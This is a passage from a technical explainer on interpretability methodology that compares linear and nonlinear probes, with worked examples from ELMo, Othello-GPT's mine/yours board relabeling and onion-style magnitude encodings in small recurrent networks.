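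selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The MLP was only 0.1 points better at the real task but 21.6 points better at memorizing the control task's random labels, so its extra capacity could easily explain its small gain on the real task.

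The probes' mistakes also suggest that the MLP did some of the computation itself. It often labeled singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected the plural-looking ending and the proper noun separately and then combined them, which a linear probe is less able to do.

Hewitt and Liang's second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, produced a larger gap. The simplest probe was bilinear, meaning it used a weighted sum of products of the two words' activations. It scored 89.0%, against 92.3% for an MLP with one hidden layer. After they chose settings that favored selectivity, an MLP with two hidden layers still beat the bilinear probe by 1.8 points. They conclude that a bilinear probe can't reach some of ELMo's information about sentence structure. That may be right, but this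 MLP was less selective than the bilinear probe (3.0 points against 7.9), so it may have computed some of the structure itself.

Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't contain the information needed for the control task. The random labels depend on word identity, which activation vectors usually encode, so a probe can score well on them partly because words are easy to recognize at the probed layer.

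High selectivity also doesn't rule out that the probe computed the variable itself, although a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), treats it as a sign that the representation encodes the variable. An MLP needs only a few hidden units to compare a with b, and an MLP that small couldn't memorize random labels for thousands of words. It would therefore be highly selective even though it computed the comparison itself. Control tasks with random labels detect memorization, but they don't show whether a probe has combined variables that the network keeps separate.

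Other variables need other controls, because the easiest shortcut may not be word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all vectors at the same position a single random label. A control can also measure a probe's capacity only if its labels follow a pattern the probe could learn. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the control labels were shuffled between whole sequences, and the control probes stayed at the baseline. Shuffling leaves no rule that applies to new sequences, so even a very powerful probe should fail on them.

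### Usable information

Information theory gives a more general way to state the problem. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class of readers, V, such as all linear probes. Each reader f receives x and assigns a probability to every possible value of the variable Y. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any reader in the class can achieve:

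H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing X, where ∅ means that the reader sees nothing:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

In the four-value example, the amount of usable information depends on the class of readers V, even though the activations stay the same. The coordinate z is −3, −1, 1 or 3, and B is 1 when z is −1 or 1. Without seeing z, the best reader assigns B = 1 a probability of one half, for a penalty of 1 bit. If V contains only logistic regressions on z, the best reader still assigns one half to every case, so z provides 1 − 1 = 0 usable bits about B. If the readers also receive z², the penalty can come arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit.

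If there is no limit on what readers can compute, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, which processing can never increase, but when readers are limited, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message contains everything the original does, but an ordinary reader learns almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. A gap between linear and nonlinear probes similarly shows that a reader has to do some computing to get the variable, but it doesn't show whether the network's later layers do that computing.

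The definition also helps explain negative gaps, where the nonlinear probe does worse than the linear one. If the nonlinear class includes every linear probe, its best probe can't have a higher average penalty than the best linear one. A nonlinear probe that does worse on this measure must therefore have had too little data or trained badly. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that grows with the complexity of the class and shrinks as the sample grows. *Refit the Probe* reports a negative gap in the second layer of one transformer, where the linear probe scored 0.560 and the MLP 0.525.

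### How to compare the probes fairly

A gap can come from how a researcher trains and scores the probes, so the linear and nonlinear probes should use the same training, validation and test examples. Closely related examples should stay in the same set. In the control task, for instance, a probe can beat chance only on words that appeared in training, so testing on new words removes any benefit from memorizing words.

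Each probe also needs its own regularization (limits on its complexity), tuned on the validation data. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang cut the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10. Tagging accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%, while accuracy on the control task fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Dropout, the most popular form of regularization for probes at the time, did not reliably help.

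Learning curves show whether a gap depends on the amount of data. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on about 40,000 sentences, then on 4,000 and 400. If the linear probe is still improving at the largest size, more data might close the gap. If the nonlinear probe needs far more examples than it does for similar variables, it is probably learning to compute the variable. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. More bits are needed when the probe is complicated or slow to learn. According to the paper, this measure doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity.

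Accuracy is a poor metric when one label is much more common than the other. If 95% of examples have the same label, a probe that always predicts that label scores 95%. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each label, isn't inflated this way, and neither is the AUC.

An untrained network is perhaps the most revealing baseline, because a gap between the probes there can't come from an encoding the network learned. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through layers with random weights and trained the same probes on the result. The table shows accuracy in percent and the gap in percentage points. For grammatical dependencies, the simpler probe is the bilinear one.

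| Activations | Part of speech: linear | MLP | Gap | Dependencies: bilinear | MLP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 97.1 | 0.8 | 79.9 | 86.5 | 6.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 97.3 | 0.1 | 89.7 | 92.5 | 2.8 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 0.4 | 84.5 | 89.5 | 5.0 |

The untrained layers have the largest gap in both tasks. Training mostly raised the simpler probe's score, whereas we would expect the opposite if ELMo had learned a nonlinear code for these variables. A researcher who looked only at layer 2 might have mistaken its 5-point gap for evidence of such a code.

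Trying nonlinear probes of several types and sizes shows whether a gap depends on the choice of probe. An MLP may miss a pattern that a probe with squared and product terms would find easily, or the reverse. If a very small nonlinear probe already achieves most of the improvement over the linear probe, memorization is a less likely explanation for the gap.

### Selectivity gaps in 25 language models

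*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of linear and nonlinear probes, covering 25 models and six languages. Li and Subramani trained both types of probe at every layer to predict a word's lexeme (its base form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense). They then subtracted the linear probe's selectivity from the nonlinear (MLP) probe's. For English, the gap was near zero or negative in most models and layers. For Chinese, German, French and Russian, it was mostly negative for inflection and near zero or slightly negative for lexemes. Turkish was the exception, with positive gaps in several model families, especially for lexemes.

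Li and Subramani conclude that a regularized linear probe can already recover most of the information about both variables. The raw accuracies support this for inflection, since linear probes scored above 90% at most depths in every language except Turkish, where they scored somewhat lower. But the selectivity gap is weak evidence, because it equals the ordinary probe gap minus the gap on the control task. When a linear probe is already close to 100% on the real task, an MLP has little room to improve there but plenty on the control task, so the selectivity gap tends to be negative. In ELMo, for example, the ordinary probe gap for parts of speech was +0.1 points and the selectivity gap was −21.5. Even a variable with a real nonlinear component could have a negative selectivity gap if the MLP was also much better at memorizing than the linear probe.

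The results for lexemes are less clear. Li and Subramani describe lexical identity as increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers, and linear accuracy did drop with depth, from 0.858 to 0.507 in BERT-base. But the MLP was only slightly more accurate at most depths, so the information seems to become harder for both probes to extract. A more flexible MLP might have found more, because this one had to distinguish a very large number of lexemes with just 64 hidden units, a bottleneck the linear probe didn't have.

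The Turkish result is worth following up, but it isn't yet good evidence of a nonlinear encoding. Turkish probes were also the most sensitive to word frequency, probably because Turkish has many rare word forms. Learning curves, or a test restricted to common words, would help show whether the positive gap comes from the encoding or from a shortage of examples.

### Measuring the gap through the output layer

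Some gaps are large because the linear score doesn't come from a trained probe. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applies the model's own output layer directly to the activation vector from an intermediate layer, a technique known as the logit lens. The linear score is the share of prompts for which this gives the correct next word. For the nonlinear score, Billa trains an MLP to adjust the vector before the output layer is applied. Billa's probe gap is the difference between the two scores.

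On geography questions, Google's Gemma-2-2B had a linear score of 0.280 at its best layer and a nonlinear score of 1.000, a gap of 0.720. On arithmetic at layer 18, the scores were 0.000 and 0.880. Billa interprets a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding, but the linear score tests only the fixed set of directions that the output layer uses. A variable could be linearly encoded along a direction the output layer doesn't use and still score zero.

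This seems to cause at least part of the gap. When Billa also tried a tuned lens, which adds a learned linear correction before the output layer, the geography score at layer 22 rose from 0.260 to 0.698. Billa attributes the remaining gap to nonlinear encoding. But the tuned lens was trained to predict ordinary text, and a linear map trained on the geography questions might score higher.

Billa also reports that an ordinary logistic probe scored above 93% at every layer for all five types of question, which would leave little room for a nonlinear probe to score higher. But these scores may be high because the classes were unbalanced. The steering experiment for sequences such as months of the year used 10 prompts with the target answer, "November", and 423 with other answers. If the probe had to separate the same two groups, it could have scored 97.7% by always answering "other".

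It is also unclear whether the gap predicts failed steering. The paper's strong correlations are for the linear score alone. Across 24 concept pairs, such as Europe and Asia, the highest linear score in any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect, depending on the model. Steering did fail in middle layers where, for several question types, the linear score was zero and the nonlinear score was high, but the low linear score alone would predict that. Across the five question types, Billa's figures give a rank correlation of −0.4 between the gap at the best layer and the strongest steering effect. We would expect a negative correlation if gaps predicted failure, but five cases are far too few to tell. Geography had by far the largest gap, yet steering still raised the probability of its target answer by 0.084.

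### Superposition can defeat a linear probe

Garg and colleagues showed that linear probes can miss linearly stored variables under superposition, when a network represents more concepts than its activation vector has coordinates. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use theoretical formulas to estimate that, with a million concepts and 100 active at a time, a nonlinear decoder needs about 920 coordinates and a linear one about 20,000. A typical language model's activation vector has around 4,096. The estimates are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors.

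For example, a network could use two coordinates to represent three concepts, at most two of which are active at once. Concept 1 adds (0.5, 0.5) to the activation vector, concept 2 adds (1, 0), and concept 3 adds (0, 1).

| Active concepts | Activation vector | Concept 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | off |
| 2 | (1, 0) | off |
| 3 | (0, 1) | off |
| 2 and 3 | (1, 1) | off |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | on |
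| 1 and 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | on |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, 1.5) | on |

The four "off" vectors form a square, and the vector for concept 1 alone lies at its center, so no straight line can separate "on" from "off". The best linear probe gets five of the seven cases right, while a nonlinear probe that checks whether the coordinates are whole numbers gets all seven. The gap appears even though every activation vector is a sum of fixed concept vectors.

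Adding a fixed shift to the activations can help distinguish this case from the four-value example. Here, adding (0.5, 0.5) turns concept 1 on and leaves the other two unchanged, whether the starting point is (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). In the four-value example, no fixed shift changes B correctly in every case. If one shift works across many contexts, the network probably stores the concept additively, and the probe gap comes from crowding.

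Missing combinations in the training data can also hide the problem. Suppose concept 1 appears in training only together with concept 2. A linear probe that outputs "on" when the first coordinate exceeds 1.25 is then perfect on the training data. But the probe misses concept 1 when it appears with concept 3, because the first coordinate is only 0.5.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this in simulations by withholding some combinations of concepts during training. With up to 500 concepts, linear probes reached an accuracy of 0.83 on the new combinations. Sparse coding, which looks for a small set of concepts whose vectors add up to the activation vector, reached 0.92 when it had to learn the concept vectors and about 0.97 when it was given the true ones. Sparse autoencoders, which are also nonlinear, did not consistently outperform linear probes on the raw activations. A researcher who tried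 only these autoencoders would have seen little or no gap and missed information that sparse coding could recover.

The difference almost disappeared on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, where linear probes averaged 95.62% and sparse coding 95.79% across eight text-classification tasks. But those tests used familiar combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations in natural text. Superposition is well supported as an explanation for probe gaps in theory and in simulations, but we don't know how often it causes them in real models.

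### When there is no gap

A gap of zero is most informative when both probes score well. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a small Llama model to identify spatial relations such as "above" and "left" in short descriptions. The linear probes were nearly perfect and matched the nonlinear ones, so the nonlinear probes added nothing on those inputs. They tested whether the model used this information by adding vectors for particular relations to its activations and checking whether its answers changed accordingly. A zero gap doesn't guarantee that a subspace intervention will work, because another variable may share the same direction, as in the four-value example.

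A small gap is much weaker evidence against nonlinear encoding when both probes score near chance. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared linear and MLP probes for 17 concepts in three language models, using a gap of 0.03 in AUC as the threshold for calling a concept nonlinear. For five hard concepts, including causation, contrast and hedging, the MLP did worse than the linear probe by 0.008 to 0.18, and Agarwal describes both as near chance. Agarwal concludes that the chosen layer barely represents these concepts. But each vector was an average over a whole passage, usually 300 to 500 tokens long, so averaging could have obscured information present at only a few tokens.

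The results also raise doubts. Two of the five hard concepts, legal formality and negation density, are also listed among the concepts whose gap exceeded +0.03, and the two reports can't both be right. For four of the five, the average AUC was only 0.39 to 0.41, below the 0.50 expected from guessing, so the probes were systematically ranking passages the wrong way round. This could be a result of how Agarwal built the data. The negative examples for these concepts were copies of the positive passages with the relevant words removed or replaced. If the two versions of a passage landed in different cross-validation folds, a probe would train on one and then be tested on a near-identical passage with the opposite label. Keeping each pair in the same fold would test this explanation.

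Two low scores can also mean that neither probe was suited to the encoding. An MLP probe failed on the small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied, even though those networks did store the variable, and stored it nonlinearly.

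## Can a badly chosen label look like a nonlinear encoding?

A poor choice of labels can keep a linear probe from finding a variable that the network stores linearly. The best-documented example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer whose representation of the game board looked nonlinear until a second group relabeled the squares.

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Black moves first. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. They trained it to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones, such as "E3, D3", without giving it the rules or a description of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the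 time.

Li and colleagues suspected that the network tracked the state of the board, so they trained probes on the activation vector to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows error rates in percent, with the range across the eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9 | 25.4–26.4 |
| Trained | 20.4–23.1 | 1.7–11.3 |

In the seventh layer, the linear probe's error was 22.2% and the MLP's was 1.7%, a gap of 20.5 points. In the untrained network, the gap never exceeded 2.5 points. The researchers repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, and the error rates barely changed.

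Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used the information. They picked a square, adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the MLP probe classified it as a different color, and let the network finish computing. They then compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and extra moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that legal play can't produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. They concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

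### From black and white to mine and yours

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that Chris Olah had predicted that the representation was linear and the MLP probe was doing its own computation on top of it, while Martin Wattenberg, a coauthor of the original paper, expected a truly nonlinear representation.

Nanda found the answer by looking at individual neurons. Some were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colors were reversed. Black usually plays the odd moves, so in both cases the neuron was responding to the opponent's disc on D1 and the player's own disc on E2.

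Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then relabeled every square as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move. They used the same trained network as Li and colleagues. With the old labels, linear probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy, while MLP probes reached 98.7%. Linear probes reached 99.6% with the new labels.

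They repeated the editing experiment too, but simply added the probe's "mine" or "yours" vector for a square to the activations at every layer.

| Edit | Average errors |
|---|---|
| None | 2.72 |
| Gradient descent through the MLP color probe | 0.12 |
| Adding a "mine" or "yours" vector | 0.10 |

### Color as a product

The algebra behind this is short. For an occupied square, let c be +1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white. Let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc belongs to the player about to move if c and p have the same sign, so ownership is m = c × p, with +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Since p × p = 1, multiplying both sides by p gives

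c = m × p.

| Ownership, m | Player to move, p | Color, c |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the network stores m and p along separate directions. A linear probe computes am + bp + d for some fixed numbers a, b and d. To read color, its output must be positive in the first and last rows and negative in the middle two. But the outputs in the first and last rows add up to 2d, and so do those in the middle two. 2d would have to be both positive and negative, so no linear probe can read color from m and p.

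An MLP can compute a square's color c from its ownership m and the turn p with two hidden units per square, because c = |m + p| − 1 and an absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. Nanda guessed that the original MLP probe had learned to combine ownership and turn this way, but the relabeling result doesn't depend on that guess.

The linear color probes still beat chance because they could detect empty squares, which made up about 47% of the total. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the color of the rest would be wrong on half of the other 53%, for an error of 26.5%. Both types of probe had roughly that error on the untrained network.

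The trained network's 20.4% is somewhat better, but a record of who placed each disc could account for the difference. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg (2026) trained classifiers on such a record, which ignores all later color changes, and they identified the state of a square with 80% accuracy. Garg then gave a linear probe the network's activations along with the record. Adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.1 points for color and raised it by 18 points for ownership. A linear color probe therefore showed almost nothing about how the network handles flipped discs, which is the hard part of tracking the board.

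Emptiness didn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on whose turn it is. A square fills when someone plays there, and it never empties again. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass on which moves have been played. The vectors these heads write point nearly opposite to the probe's "empty" directions (an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 is exactly opposite). Immediately after those heads, a linear probe told empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

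If the network had placed "yours", "empty" and "mine" at −1, 0 and 1 on a single line, "empty" would have been the middle value, and a linear probe would have detected it poorly, as with variable B in the four-value example. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that represents the squares and their possible states separately. One of its axes separates empty squares from occupied ones, and another separates the current player's discs from the opponent's.

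### Why the evidence pointed the wrong way

Li and colleagues correctly reported a large gap between linear and nonlinear probes, a clean baseline from an untrained network and an edit that worked, but these results did not rule out a linear code for a related variable.

The gap was large because the MLP could multiply two linearly stored variables, m and p. The baseline was clean because an untrained network doesn't compute which discs have flipped, so the MLP had no m to combine with p. The gap appeared once training created m in linear form. A clean baseline therefore shows that the nonlinear probe relies on something the network learned, but the network may still store it linearly.

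The edit worked for a similar reason. When c = m × p, the derivative of c with respect to m is p, so to turn a square black, gradient descent through an MLP that computes this product raises m on black's turns and lowers it on white's. The edit can therefore move activations along the same line as the later vector additions, with the right sign for each position. It could also have changed p, but there were so few errors afterward that this can't have done much harm. A fixed "make this black" vector has the same sign on every turn, so it would push m the wrong way on one player's turns. A researcher who tried one would have seen a linear edit fail and a nonlinear edit succeed, and would probably have become more confident in the wrong conclusion that the encoding was nonlinear.

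Learning curves might have raised doubts that color was nonlinearly encoded. Garg trained new probes on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the earlier studies used. The MLP reached only 89.2% on color, while a linear probe trained on the same positions reached 98.6% on ownership. This suggests that the MLP was computing its label, but the comparison requires already having thought of the better label.

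### Testing for a hidden context variable

Nanda's first probes suggest a more direct test. Nanda kept the color labels but trained one linear probe on positions with black to move and another on positions with white to move. Both were close to perfect. Their black-versus-white directions were nearly opposite, and each probe worked fairly well on the other player's positions once Nanda flipped its output, though less well on corner squares. The algebra predicts this because, with p fixed, c equals m in one group and −m in the other, and a linear probe can read either.

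A stratified probe works for any context variable a researcher suspects, such as the speaker in a dialogue or the language of a text. The researcher splits the examples by context, trains a linear probe within each group, and compares the probes' directions.

| Accuracy within groups | Directions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Nearly opposite | The label may be a product of the context and a linearly stored variable |
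| High | Nearly the same | One direction, with a threshold that depends on the context |
| High | Unrelated | The network stores the variable differently in each context |
| Low | Any | The wrong context variable, or another cause |

Opposite probe directions in two groups aren't enough to show that the label was the problem. If we split the four-value example by the sign of z, separate linear probes classify B perfectly within each group, and their directions are opposite, as in Othello-GPT. But multiplying B (recoded as ±1) by the sign of z gives a new variable that alternates +1, −1, +1, −1 along the line. No linear probe classifies more than 75% of those cases correctly.

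The researcher therefore has to finish by training one linear probe on the new variable across all contexts. In Othello-GPT, that probe's 99.6% accuracy justifies the relabeling. The accuracy of separate probes for each context wouldn't be enough, because a set of linear probes with a rule for choosing between them is itself a nonlinear probe. If the researcher tries many context variables, one is also likely to seem helpful by chance, so random splits into groups of the same size are needed as a baseline.

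The context variable also needs a careful definition. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes the rule that a player with no legal move misses a turn. After one such pass, black plays the even-numbered moves, so splitting positions by odd and even moves would mix the two players' positions. Nanda set aside games with passes. The network's input doesn't mark passes, yet Garg found that the network's top prediction was still legal in 98.67% of positions after a pass. The network apparently tracks whose turn it is instead of just counting moves.

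Interchange interventions allow a similar check. Suppose a researcher believes that a subspace holds a square's color, but it holds m. Swapping the subspace produces the predicted color only if the same player is to move in the base and the source. If that is true of half the pairs, and the output fully reveals the color, the IIA will be 50%, the same as for swapping nothing. The researcher can find the mistake by scoring the two kinds of pair separately, because the IIA will be 100% for pairs with the same player to move and 0% for the rest.

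### Is color still encoded nonlinearly?

Li and colleagues were still right about the question they asked, because color does meet the definition of a nonlinear encoding. Nanda and colleagues write that their results don't contradict the earlier ones.

They also suggest that what counts as a natural variable may be "in the eye of the beholder". Their example is a network that calculates the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron that holds the squared distance. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance. But Newton's law uses the squared distance, so we could equally call it a linear representation of the quantity the network needs.

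For most diagnostic purposes, the choice in that example is a matter of wording. Distance and squared distance determine each other, so copying one from a source input also copies the other, and a probe with a threshold on one can be converted into a probe with a threshold on the other. But color and ownership don't determine each other unless we also know whose turn it is. The two labels therefore lead to different predictions about what happens when a researcher copies a value from a position with black to move into one with white to move, and an experiment can show which prediction is right.

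The choice also matters if later layers use only one of the two variables. In Othello, flipping the color of every disc and giving the turn to the other player doesn't change the legal moves, so a network that predicts legal moves needs ownership but not color. The vector additions show that Othello-GPT does use ownership. They reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11 even in the second half of the game, when the network often computes the legal moves before the layer where the whole board becomes readable.

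If any relabeling were allowed, no encoding would count as nonlinear, because a researcher could always define a new variable as whatever some linear probe reads. In the four-value example, z is encoded linearly, but calling z "the variable" explains little if the network's output depends separately on the sign and magnitude of z. A relabeling is more convincing if the researcher can say what the network uses the new variable for, and if the same edit changes that variable in every context.

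### Later replications

Several studies have since found the same linear code. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg trained linear ownership probes that were 99% accurate, and adding the probes' vectors left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. But they and Garg used the original paper's network architecture and game, and Garg also used the same weights.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) ran a stronger test in *MetaOthello* by training new networks on games with different rules. In one variant, only the outermost trapped discs change color, and in another, trapped discs disappear from the board. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked in each game, and so did edits by vector addition. In networks trained on two games at once, vectors from one game's probes could be used to edit the board of the other game nearly as well as vectors from that game's own probes. The relabeling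 therefore works in more than one trained network and under rules other than Othello's.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They compared what the models had learned by aligning their representations, with accuracies of up to 99%. This is good evidence that many kinds of network learn the board, but it doesn't test the relabeling, because they did not compare linear probes for color with linear probes for ownership.

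## What does a case look like in which every linear intervention failed?

Researchers found a linear code in Othello-GPT by using a better label. Csordás and colleagues studied small recurrent networks in which a second label didn't help. Two linear hypotheses failed, and they could edit the variable only after they stopped assuming that it had its own subspace. They also trained the same kind of network in six sizes, and the linear search failed on the smallest but succeeded on the largest.

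A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single activation vector, called the hidden state, which it updates after each token. These networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common design with the update rule

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t.

Here u_t is new content computed from the current token and the old state, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The update gate z_t has a number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, and the closer that number is to 1, the more the new content replaces the old.

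The network had to repeat a random sequence. It read up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and after a start signal it output them in order. During output, each token it produced became its next input. Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each size, with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 numbers, and tested them on 5,000 new sequences. The smallest networks repeated 95% of the sequences without error, those of size 64 repeated 97%, and the larger ones repeated nearly all of them.

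In this setup, the hidden state after the last token is all the network carries into the output phase, so it must contain the whole sequence. If a search of that vector fails, the reason can't be that it looked in the wrong place or that the network doesn't use the information.

### Two linear hypotheses

The researchers first guessed that the network stores the token at each position in a separate linear subspace. Standard DAS swaps a preset number of coordinates, but a network might use more coordinates for the first token, which is always present, than for the ninth, which is often missing. So along with the rotation, they trained an assignment of each rotated coordinate to one position or to none. Unassigned coordinates could hold other information, such as the length of the sequence.

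Suppose the desired output is b, d, a, c, and the swap covers positions 1 and 3. The base has random tokens at positions 1 and 3, and the source has random tokens at positions 2 and 4. Copying the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the source into the base should make the network output b, d, a, c. A swap counted as successful only if the network got the entire sequence right, so leaving the state unchanged would score close to zero.

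The second hypothesis was that each subspace holds a pair of neighboring tokens. With feedback, pairs are enough for most of the task, because the network can match the token it has just produced to the first member of a pair and output the second. It needs another mechanism if a token occurs twice. Under this hypothesis, changing one token means swapping both pairs that contain it. The researchers changed one position at a time and kept the neighboring tokens the same in the base and the source.

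| Hidden size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Single-token swap | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Token-pair swap | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At size 256, a researcher who swapped only single tokens would have scored 0.18 and might have suspected a nonlinear encoding. Swapping pairs scored 0.97, which shows that the encoding was linear and that the researcher would have been testing the wrong variable, much as "black" and "white" were the wrong labels in Othello-GPT. A linear probe could decode the tokens from these networks with an accuracy of 0.89, although a swap couldn't change them one by one.

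The pair test is also easier to pass than the single-token test. A network that keeps each token in its own subspace will pass it, because swapping the two pairs around a token copies everything the single-token swap would have copied. The pair swap's failure at sizes 48 and 64 is therefore evidence against both hypotheses.

### Was the search too weak for small networks?

Perhaps small networks do have the subspaces, but gradient descent can't find them in so few dimensions. As a positive control, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs of the same sizes on the same task without feedback, giving them only a blank token at each output step.

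| Hidden size, no feedback | 48 | 64 | 128 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token swap | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Token-pair swap | 0.18 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

At size 64, the networks without feedback repeated the sequences perfectly, and the pair swap scored 0.95 on them, compared with 0.01 on the networks with feedback. The method can therefore find pair subspaces in a state of 64 numbers. The control is much weaker evidence that it can find subspaces for single tokens, because the single-token swap scored only 0.37.

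The control failed at size 48. The pair swap scored 0.18, and the networks without feedback hadn't learned the task well. So the failed search at this size is weak evidence by itself, and the evidence for a nonlinear encoding comes mainly from size 64.

The controls have another gap because all of these swaps used rotations, which keep perpendicular directions perpendicular. If a network stores two variables along directions that aren't perpendicular, no rotation can give each variable its own coordinate, but a more general invertible linear map can. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) encountered this problem in recurrent networks that had to output as many tokens as they had read. DAS sometimes found only a rough match or none, so they extended it to general linear maps.

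Csordás and colleagues showed only that every rotation they trained failed. But their probes make a linear code with non-orthogonal directions unlikely. If some linear map gave each position its own coordinates, a linear probe could normally read the token from them, and at size 64 the linear probe scored 0.01.

### What the gates suggested

After both hypotheses failed, the researchers looked at the update gates. In the networks of size 1,024, the gates closed sharply and at different positions in the sequence for different coordinates. A coordinate keeps its content once its gate has closed, so each token ends up in a different part of the state. In the networks of size 64, all the gates closed gradually and together.

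As an invented example, suppose the gates close gradually, with every gate at 0.8 for the first token, 0.3 for the second and 0.1 for the third. The first token's content enters with a weight of 0.8, and the next two updates shrink this to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.50. The second token's weight ends at 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the third's at 0.1. All three tokens occupy the same coordinates, with the earliest at the largest scale.

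This led to a third hypothesis, that the direction of a token's contribution gives its symbol and the magnitude gives its position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to remove the outer layer before it can read the next one.

### A three-token example

The paper includes a toy model in which the scale shrinks by a factor of 0.4 at each position. Suppose there are three symbols, K = (1, 0, 0), M = (0, 1, 0) and T = (0, 0, 1). The state for the sequence M, K, M is

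1 × M + 0.4 × K + 0.16 × M = (0.4, 1.16, 0).

The network decodes it by outputting the token with the largest coordinate. It then receives that token as feedback and subtracts it at the right scale.

| Step | State | Output | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 1.16, 0) | M | 1 × M |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.16, 0) | K | 0.4 × K |
| 3 | (0, 0.16, 0) | M | 0.16 × M |

Decoding works for any sequence if the factor is below 0.5, because the later tokens together then weigh less than the current one. With a factor of 0.4, their weights add up to at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …, or about 0.67 of the current token's weight. Csordás and colleagues trained five networks with this scheme built in, and all five repeated every validation sequence correctly.

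Suppose we want to change the second token from K to T, so that the output becomes M, T, M. We take T, T, K as the source because its second token is T. Its state is (0.16, 0, 1.4). Copying the K and T coordinates from the source into the base gives (0.16, 1.16, 1.4), which decodes as T, M, M. The swap also copied the source's first token. Other directions don't help, because any direction that separates K from T at the second position also separates them at the first and third.

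The correct edit adds 0.4 × (T − K), which turns the state into (0, 1.16, 0.4). This decodes as M, T, M.

### An edit built for the magnitude code

The edit that Csordás and colleagues used on the real networks has the same form. To replace the token at position j, they computed

s_j = g ⊙ γ^j + βj + b

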